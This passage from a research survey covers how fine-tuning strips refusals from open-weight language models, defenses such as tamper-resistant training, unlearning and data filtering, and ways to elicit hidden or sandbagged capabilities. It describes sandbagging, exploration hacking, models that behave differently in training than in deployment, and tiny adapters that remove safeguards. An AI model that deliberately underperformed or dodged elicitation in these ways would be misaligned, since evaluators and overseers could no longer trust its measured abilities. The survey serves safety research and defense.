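Openly harmful data often produces higher rates. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts on other subjects. Insecure code produced lower rates in Nadaf's own training runs, with misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. The same code with an educational framing produced them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, which reverses the original result, in which the framing prevented misalignment. Nadaf also cites *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which reports that the effect largely fails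 to reproduce across open-weight models.

The models that Domingues and colleagues tested differed widely in how much their behavior changed. The average change across behaviors and datasets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be due to reduced ability. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because of its architecture. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention, and the LoRA adapters did not modify the mechanism that replaces attention in the other 48.

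## How safeguards are lost through fine-tuning and how they might be made to last

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Later fine-tuning can weaken or remove that behavior, sometimes by accident. If the weights are public, anyone can do the fine-tuning, so researchers study tamper resistance, or how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to a model's weights or activations. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A defense can only make this harder, and how much harder depends on what a person would have to supply to undo it.

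### Why safety training is often thin

In pretraining, a model learns a lot of chemistry, biology and programming, some of which could help someone do harm. Safety training comes later, is much shorter, and mostly changes whether the model answers. The knowledge stays in the weights because a model can learn to refuse without losing it. Once the model gives the refusal in a training example a probability of 99%, the remaining loss is about 0.01 bits, so training has almost nothing left to change, even if the model still has the harmful knowledge.

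Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), describe the result of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around capabilities that stay mostly intact. A later round of fine-tuning that calls for one of those capabilities restores it with little data. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many chat models depends on very few internal directions. Losing a safeguard of this kind is therefore elicitation in Donoway and colleagues' sense, since the update needs to carry only a few bits of information.

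### TamperBench

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well refusals survive tampering in 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The tests covered nine kinds of tampering: two that fine-tune the model on harmless data, six that fine-tune it on harmful data, and one that directly changes its internal representations. For each model and each kind of tampering, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging one.

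A second language model gave each answer to a harmful request a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, based on whether it was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was. To measure usefulness, the researchers used 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects. They counted a setting only if it lowered the model's score by no more than 10%, so a model that started at 45% had to score at least 40.5%. Without this limit, the search would favor settings that ruin the model. One such setting cut Qwen3-8B's score from 59% to 18%, and a model that damaged may agree to harmful requests but is unlikely to give useful answers to them.

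In the worst case, all 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Even fine-tuning on harmless data raised the scores, though by less, probably because harmless examples contain nothing to refuse, so training on them does nothing to preserve refusals.

The scores need careful reading, because an answer can score low for reasons other than safety. These are averages over the malicious kinds of tampering:

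| Model | Harmfulness | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 0.76 | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.84 | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.84 | 10% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.85 | 10% |

The smallest model refused nearly as rarely as the 8-billion-weight version, and looked safer only because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. The post-trained Qwen3-4B refused somewhat more often than its base version and gave harmful answers of slightly lower quality. The pattern was reversed in the Llama family, where the 1-billion-weight instruction-trained model refused 12% of requests after tampering, compared with 20% for the base version, and gave more detailed answers. Post-training can evidently make a model more helpful to someone who tampers with it.

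In a shorter set of tests, larger models were no better protected against harmful fine-tuning. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

### Training against simulated tampering

Some defenses try to prepare a model for later fine-tuning by simulating it. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model, tampers with the copy, measures how harmful it has become, and then adjusts the original so that the same tampering would do less damage. In simplified form, training looks for weights θ that minimize

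H(A(θ)) + λL(θ)

A(θ) is the weights after simulated tampering, H is the harmfulness of the resulting model, and L is the original model's loss on ordinary tasks. The constant λ sets how much ordinary performance counts. Suppose two versions of a model both refuse every harmful request, but after simulated tampering one complies with 80% of them and the other with 30%. Ordinary safety training rates the two versions equally, while this method rates the 30% version higher.

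The model defended with TAR, a method of this type by Tamirisa and colleagues, held up best of the five defended models in TamperBench. Its worst-case harmfulness was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. After malicious tampering, it still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model, so some of its refusal training lasted.

TAR lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to about 18% before any tampering. Part of the drop occurred because the model often failed to give the letter of its chosen option. But when Hossain and colleagues used a grader that accepted answers in other forms, the score rose only to 24%. The limit on lost usefulness doesn't count this loss, because it is measured against each model's own score before tampering.

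CRL, which trains a model to keep its activations for harmful and harmless requests apart, protected better against accidental loss of safeguards than against malicious tampering. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the CRL-trained model averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model (lower is better). After malicious tampering, both averaged 0.85.

The researchers also applied seven published defenses to three models each. Four defenses left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended average on both instruction-following models. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 10% and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more. TAR lowered the average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models.

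Some of these defenses work against the weaker tampering their designers had in mind. Hossain and colleagues tuned one of them, Booster, against a much milder form of harmful fine-tuning, which lowered Qwen3-8B's score after tampering from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version, every model still scored at least 0.82 with either Booster or a variant of TAR.

Simulation is limited because A(θ) can cover only a few of the changes a person might make. Casper and colleagues note that each method trains against a narrow class of tampering, and they suggest trying a more diverse one. They also note that papers introducing defenses often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but independent testers have found that even the best methods last for only several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer usually reduce the model's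 general knowledge and fluency.

### Unlearning

Unlearning targets the dangerous knowledge itself instead of the model's refusal to share it. One common method, RMU, pushes a model's activations on a dangerous subject toward a random vector while keeping its activations on other subjects the same. Circuit breaking similarly trains adapters so that activations on harmful examples point at right angles to their original direction, which disrupts how later layers process them.

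Both methods can make a model fail questions about the subject, but that failure doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. A better test is to fine-tune the model on unrelated text. Such text can't teach the missing subject, so if the knowledge returns, it must still have been in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues ran this test on models with circuit breaking, and the protection quickly stopped working. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that other leading unlearning methods also failed after fine-tuning on a handful of unrelated examples, and concludes that unlearning has tended to obscure hazardous knowledge without removing it.

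Refusal training and unlearning both hide an ability that the model still has, so a small amount of fine-tuning can restore it. If the model had never learned the relevant material, someone would have to supply that material first.

### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues tested that idea by training language models from scratch without text on dangerous biology. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A looser filter passed some of these documents to a classifier, which kept the ones it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

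They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless questions used as a proxy for knowledge of dangerous biology. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge the answers without seeing the options. With the options listed, they did better, and circuit breaking suppressed more of the knowledge than filtering did. The models' general abilities did not decline.

The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues tampered with the filtered models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject. O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that performance can improve with that much training, but it stayed well below that of the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on unrelated text had no effect, as one would expect if the knowledge was absent.

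Three hundred million tokens is a small amount of fine-tuning, about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Getting the right text is probably the harder part. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. Nobody has measured how much effort assembling a dataset that works would take. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that a developer could put the missing content back fairly efficiently, while an adversary would find it quite expensive.

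The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats filtering harmful examples out of training data as promising but unproven. It states that filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning "10 times more effectively" than defenses added afterwards, and that it may also affect useful abilities. The report cites a single study for the figure, and the figure matches the result in *Deep Ignorance*. There, the factor of ten describes how much fine-tuning a safeguard withstood on one subject in models of one size, not how much misuse filtering would prevent.

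Bengio and colleagues say a key gap in the evidence is how well technical safeguards for open-weight models work in practice. They add that these safeguards are easier to remove than those of closed models, that nobody can recall published weights, and that researchers still struggle to test safeguards reliably.

Filtering also has practical drawbacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that experiments with pretraining data are expensive, prone to error, and slow to produce results. A developer may discover a mistake in the filter only after training the whole model. Developers could instead confine dangerous knowledge to a small group of weights during training and delete those weights before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that this produces two models from one training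 run, so a developer could keep the complete version for trusted users.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

A filter always misses something, and a model may pick up parts of a subject from the text that remains. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second measure, using medicine as a harmless test subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Leaving out the details of the optimizer, the two kinds of step are

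θ ← θ − η∇L(ordinary text)

θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text)

Here η is the size of an ordinary step, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and c sets the strength of the suppression. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed in fine-tuning before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did:

| Weights in the model | Filtering only | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
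|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression tripled the amount for the smallest model and multiplied it by 20 for the largest. RMU, applied after pretraining with the same number of medical tokens, always increased it by less than 50%. So the timing seems to matter more than the number of medical tokens used. Glarou and Jaggi have not yet looked inside the models to find out why. The damage was mostly limited to medicine, with a little in biology, the nearest subject.

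All the models eventually caught up. Even for the largest, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the pretraining text.

That is also less than a hundredth of the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two figures come from different kinds of test. To pass Glarou and Jaggi's, a model had to match one trained on general educational web pages at predicting medical papers, and learning the papers' style and vocabulary probably helps a lot with that. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions about particular facts.

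### Pretraining curricula

The order in which a model learns tasks may also affect what later fine-tuning does to it. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained tiny two-layer transformers on two tasks: copying the first symbol of a string and copying the last. The model had to work out from four examples which task applied. Some models saw both tasks equally often throughout training. Others began with one task making up 90% of their training data and moved gradually to an even mix.

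The researchers then trained the models to refuse one of the tasks. Models that had learned the tasks together, from an even mix, began refusing the other task too, while those that had learned them in sequence mostly kept it. The results differed because the two groups solved the tasks in different ways. Disabling the attention part of the second layer cut accuracy on both tasks to roughly half in the models trained on an even mix. In the models trained in sequence, it cut accuracy to 2% on one task and left it at 99% on the other. These models had built largely separate mechanisms for the two tasks, so refusal training could change one without disturbing the other.

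A second experiment trained two groups of models on an artificial language with rules about which words could go together. Both groups saw the same total amount of rule-breaking text and ended with training on correct sentences only, but one group saw mostly correct sentences early on. Both groups then followed the rules almost perfectly in free writing. With prompts designed to trigger a particular rule, however, the group that had seen mostly correct sentences early on broke it less often.

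This is useful evidence about making safety training more precise, but Bruijns and colleagues did not test whether the refusals would survive attempts to remove them. If a dangerous skill has its own mechanism, a developer might be able to delete it more easily before release, but a refusal that touches only one mechanism might also be easier to undo. It is unknown whether the order of pretraining makes such a difference in large language models, which learn thousands of overlapping tasks.

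### Facts in the prompt and general skills

If a filtered model lacks only information, supplying that information should restore the ability without any training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail even when the answer was in the prompt.

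No model resisted fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. The abstracts supplied the information that filtering had kept the models from learning, and fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking, which had only hidden the models' ability to use that information.

This was an easy test of how well a model can use documents, because the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. A real project would require finding the right papers, judging them and combining what they report. Human experts are better at this than novices, and Casper and colleagues think the same may hold for models, but they know of no direct test in large models. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises a different concern. If a model can't produce what was missing from its pretraining unless someone supplies it, a government could filter pretraining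 data to keep political information from the model's users.

Filtering is less effective against behavior that needs no special information. O'Brien and colleagues tested other researchers' models, which had been trained on data with toxic and otherwise harmful text removed, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model can learn to be rude from almost any large collection of text. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out scientific knowledge has worked for whole fields but not for some narrower topics, and that filtering was ineffective in one test on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

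Skills that grow out of general ability are probably the hardest to prevent by filtering training data. In the calculation experiments described earlier, models that practiced only single operations could then solve problems that combined several. Breaking into a computer system may likewise be a chain of steps that ordinary programming teaches. If so, removing descriptions of break-ins from the training data would leave most of the skill in place, and removing the programming would ruin the model for legitimate work. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem, since offensive hacking and defensive security draw on much of the same knowledge.

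## Testing what a model could do after fine-tuning

Before a developer decides how to release a model, evaluators often test it for dangerous abilities, usually by prompting it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the worst behavior testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. A small, cheap update can greatly raise a low score.

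Fine-tuning a model before testing it should give a better estimate of what it can do. This is hard to check because nobody knows an ordinary model's true ability, so researchers deliberately hide an ability in a model and see which methods recover it.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained the password-locked models mentioned earlier, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights learned to write code as badly as Pythia-1B, a small older model, when the password was missing. The researchers then tried to restore the hidden performance without the password. Because they could also test the models with the password, they knew how much performance there was to recover.

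Fine-tuning on correct answers needed very little data. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving competition mathematics, training repeatedly on a single worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, required a few hundred examples. Each MMLU answer is a choice among four options, so it carries at most 2 bits of information, while a full solution provides evidence at every step that the model should stop imitating a weaker model.

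Training on one locked subject also restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. Training on a subject that had never been locked restored much less.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on solutions from Llama-7B, which is mediocre at these tasks, ended up better than Llama-7B but often well below their own hidden level, and adding more Llama-7B solutions did not close the gap. An evaluator could likewise fail to bring out a model's full ability when the model is better at a task than anyone who could demonstrate it.

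If nobody can write good examples but a program can check answers, reinforcement learning is an alternative. Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked models write answers, trained them on the best ones and repeated this. The training recovered most of the programming ability but much less of the mathematical ability. Pythia-1B solves almost no competition math problems, so a model that imitated it rarely produced a correct answer to learn from.

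These locks may be easier to undo than a weakness that arises naturally, because the researchers added them by fine-tuning at the end of training. To test this, they trained tiny models with the lock in place from the start, on a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, which was still a small amount.

By design, the experiments show whether fine-tuning can recover the capabilities a password already brings out, but not how much further it could improve a model.

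### Circuit-broken models and steering

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering as ways to recover hidden abilities. They tested password-locked models and a more resistant kind that they built using circuit breaking. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds, but steering did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. They recommend fine-tuning whenever an evaluator can do it.

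Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found that steering had failed partly because of how researchers applied it. Instead of adding a fixed vector to the activations h, Le and colleagues set the position of h along a direction v, of length 1, to a chosen value t:

h → h − (h·v)v + tv

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the position along the direction was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it had the password. The score stayed low until the position reached about 31, then rose steeply. Adding 50 to the locked position raises it only to 22, which is too low. Deleting the direction sets the position to 0, which is also too low, and recovered 26% of the gap. Setting the position to 68 recovered nearly all of the gap.

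Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, this method closed 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. On models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it closed 99% of the gap for the instruction-trained Mistral-7B and 94% for the base version, but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. The edit sets one number in each of five layers, so undoing a lock can take as small a change as the one that raised Qwen's mathematics scores.

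An evaluator would find the method harder to use than these results suggest, because the target value comes from the model's activations when it performs at full ability. Le and colleagues could get those activations by supplying the password, which an evaluator may not have. Directions found on one subject also worked on another, but directions found for one way of hiding an ability did not work for another. All of the fixed edits they tried failed on circuit-broken models.

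Fine-tuning thus remains the more general tool. In November 2026, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* still described supervised fine-tuning as a strong approach to recovering hidden abilities and the most widely used one.

### When fine-tuning puts a bound on risk

A low score even after fine-tuning is reassuring only under certain assumptions. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes these assumptions for two risks.

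When the risk is that people will modify the model to do harm, the evaluator has to compare the testers with those people. A hundred skilled contractors may be a fair substitute for a lone terrorist, but no team can substitute for everyone who will work on AI in the coming years. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the test as methods improve.

The other risk is that the model does worse in tests than it will in use. Researchers call this sandbagging when it is deliberate. Fine-tuning can remove the underperformance only if it also occurs on the training tasks and lowers the model's reward or raises its loss there. Even then, training may not remove it.

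The first condition can fail when there are few tasks. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms on just one of the ten, there is an even chance that it is never trained on that task. Redwood Research notes that ordinary training is more likely to remove the behavior if the model underperforms on many tasks, but underperforming on only a few can make its scores suspiciously uneven.

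The second condition requires good examples or good grading, and people may be unable to provide either for a model that surpasses them. They can delay this problem by spending much longer on an example than the model would, such as a week instead of five minutes. But a model's best strategy may also differ from a human's. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did. Training such an agent to copy people could lower its score.

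The third condition can fail even with a good training signal. A handful of examples may be too few. If a model underperforms on only one task in a thousand, this adds so little to the average loss that training may not remove the habit. That would matter if a single success were enough to cause serious harm.

Another weakness of RL is that it can only reinforce answers the model produces. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) report that RL failed to restore the hidden abilities of some models they had trained to resist it. SFT on correct examples restored them quickly, in one case raising accuracy from 80% to 98% in ten steps. A flat score during RL is therefore weak evidence that an ability is missing. Redwood Research suggests telling the model which strategies to try and checking that it follows them.

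Combining SFT and RL can help when the only supervisor is weaker than the model. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a 2026 paper, tested this on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. SFT on the weaker supervisor's answers broke the model's habit of underperforming, and RL then recovered the rest of its ability. RL alone almost always taught the model to exploit the grader. The combination failed when the model could distinguish training from deployment, because it could then perform well in training and underperform again in deployment.

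### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b this way before releasing its weights in August 2025. It fine-tuned private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

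OpenAI compared the results with those of its reasoning model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On further tests from SecureBio, an outside organization, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

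The model improved partly because it stopped refusing. The released version scored zero on one set of long-form questions because it declined to answer them. The fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of only about 20%. Testing the released version would therefore have revealed almost nothing about its knowledge.

Cybersecurity scores hardly changed. The original model had never refused those tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges.

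OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues found that on most biology tests, some existing open-weight model did about as well as gpt-oss, and this finding contributed to the decision to release the model.

The tests could not rule out a more dangerous version of the model. The training sets were small and left out some skills, and the model had only basic tools. The researchers also did not restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, which might have supplied missing knowledge. They did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated what those models could do in the worst case.

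Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing each release with existing models could miss a gradual rise to dangerous capabilities, since each model may be only slightly more capable than the last. They therefore recommend assessing absolute risk as well.

### Plotting the score against the size of the update

A single score after a large training run doesn't show how easily someone could get there. The work on small updates suggests a more informative test, which is to fine-tune copies of a model with more and more trained parameters and plot the scores. Take two made-up models that start at 25% on a test and reach 65% with full fine-tuning:

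| Trained parameters | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 27% |
| 1 million | 65% | 45% |
| 100 million | 65% | 63% |

Both columns follow the logistic curve described earlier, but Model A's rises far sooner. This suggests that the ability was already in Model A's weights, while Model B probably had to learn more.

An evaluator could also put bits on the horizontal axis, measured as excess description length at a fixed learning rate. The number of examples is a better guide to the resources misuse would require than the number of trained parameters. Training only 100 parameters can still take a lot of compute, because every step runs the whole model.

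In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partner organizations prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed on some tests. Another team had to identify those two. It classified one model correctly without training the models and two when it could train them.

Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the relevant test restored full performance in both underperforming models, though the researchers confirmed this for one of them only after the game. That model's score on a set of hacking challenges rose by about 35 points after fine-tuning but by only 13 with its password, so the size of a gain is a poor measure of how much a model was hiding.

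Models that were not deliberately underperforming also improved. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and an ordinary Llama model gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. These gains are false alarms when testing for deliberate underperformance, but they are useful for estimating what a model could do after a little fine-tuning, provided that they reflect the ability in question.

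A steep rise in score after fine-tuning sometimes doesn't reflect a latent capability. After seeing one game of tic-tac-toe, most of the models won nearly every time, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves. A steep rise can also come from learning the answer format or recalling memorized test questions. The testers also kept whichever training checkpoint scored highest, which tends to exaggerate the gain because some checkpoints score well by luck.

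An early rise in score would be more convincing evidence of a latent ability if evaluators first taught the format with unrelated questions, wrote new test questions, and chose the checkpoint using a separate set. They could also give the same small updates to a model they know lacks the ability, such as one trained from scratch on filtered data. If that model's score rises just as fast, the test is measuring something other than latent ability.

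Little improvement from the smallest updates can also be misleading. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B barely improved with TinyLoRA but improved greatly with steering vectors, so evaluators should try more than one kind of update. Circuit breaking could prevent the smallest updates from bringing out an ability. The choice of training tasks matters too. In Taylor and colleagues' game, one model underperformed only on the hacking challenges, and training it on other tests did not restore its score on them.

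On long tasks, tests that score only whether the model finishes the task can also miss improvement, because an update can make each step more reliable well before the model starts to complete whole tasks. Scoring the steps separately would show the improvement much earlier.

Researchers can calibrate the test on password-locked models because they know what each one can do. But Taylor and colleagues warn that these models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform strategically without being trained to.

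### What codes and company frameworks require

The EU's main text on such testing is the safety chapter of its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against them since August 2, 2026 (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). The safety chapter covers only models that pose systemic risk, and its drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

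*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines elicitation as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities" and other properties to measure the full range likely to be attainable. Its definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. When developers assess risk, "the model" generally includes its most advanced versions with few or no safeguards, so testing only a version that refuses dangerous requests would not be enough.

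The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the detailed requirement in Appendix 3.2 of the code. Companies that sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimize both under-elicitation and deception. The methods must match the abilities of potential misusers and the way the company expects people to use the model. Fine-tuning is one example, along with better prompts, tools and more computing power per answer. For an open-weight model, matching the abilities of misusers seems to require fine-tuning, because misusers can fine-tune the model themselves.

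METR (2025), an independent evaluator, turned the code into a sample framework that companies can adapt. The framework calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and for safety margins to account for abilities that the tests miss. For open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss model card states that a rigorous assessment should cover the feasible ways a malicious party could modify the model, including fine-tuning.

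The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) recommends that evaluators judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could extract through fine-tuning, whereas a closed model can be judged as its developer intends to run it, with its refusals and monitoring in place. The framework also sets a lower threshold for dangerous capabilities in open-weight models, because more people can modify them and run them without safeguards.

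## What small updates mean for releasing model weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct a mistake after release. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI could stop distributing the weights, but existing copies would keep working.

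### Passing on a modification

Once a model's weights are public, skilled users can strip its safeguards and publish the result, so ordinary users don't need to train anything. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts possible misusers by skill. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers can train a LoRA adapter on a single machine, and professional teams can do much more.

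Casper and colleagues write that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, reports that "abliterated" models, whose makers have removed the internal direction behind refusals, showed almost no guardrails in a pilot benchmark.

Small updates make modifications easier to share. These are approximate file sizes for a model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes per number:

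| What someone shares | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The whole modified model | 8 billion | 16 gigabytes |
| A rank-1 LoRA adapter | 3 million | 6 megabytes |
| One steering vector | 4,096 | 8 kilobytes |
| A TinyLoRA adapter | 13 | 26 bytes |

The recipient also needs the original model, but anyone can download that. Morris and colleagues tested their 13-number update only on mathematics. But in many chat models, refusal depends on very few directions, so a file of a few kilobytes may be enough to remove it.

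Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face already struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Current methods for working out which models descend from which compare whole sets of weights, and would need millions of comparisons. An update of only a few kilobytes could also be emailed instead of shared on a platform.

A large model is expensive to run even if the adapter added to it is tiny. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, would take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per weight. The framework therefore predicts that misuse of the largest open-weight models will come mainly from well-resourced groups. But if one such group shares its adapter, others need to pay only to run the model.

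### Fine-tuning through a provider

Some developers keep their models' weights private but let customers fine-tune the models on the developers' servers. The customer uploads training examples and can use the resulting model, but never receives its weights. The developer can screen the examples, test the model, monitor its use and close the customer's account.

Screening is the weakest of these controls. Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful training data as an unsolved problem, and in several of the studies they cite, researchers removed safeguards through hosted fine-tuning services. The 6,000 insecure-code examples that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned looked like ordinary answers to programming requests. Limiting the amount of data would not help much either, since training on a single worked solution was often enough to unlock a password-locked model. Testing the fine-tuned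 model could catch some problems that screening misses, and if both fail, the provider can still withdraw the model.

A developer can also use such a service as a trial before publishing weights. Casper and colleagues point out that the developer would then usually leave the training data unrestricted, to see how people might misuse the model after release.

Another compromise is to publish most of a model's layers and run the rest on the developer's servers. This works only if outsiders can't rebuild the private layers, and Casper and colleagues say attackers can easily do so when the private portion is small. The developer therefore has to withhold a substantial part, which slows the model because the two parts must keep exchanging data.

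### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to limit a model's hacking ability before publishing its weights. Its previous model, Kimi K3, had few safeguards against use for hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that British and American government institutes ran before K3's open-weight release in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 was far behind the leading US models at offensive hacking but ahead of other open-weight models, and it helped to develop attacks without objecting. Since there were no refusals to remove, only K3's skill limited what someone could do by misusing it.

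K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily as post-training increased. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the RL mix. For the open-weight version, it removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

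Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
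|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

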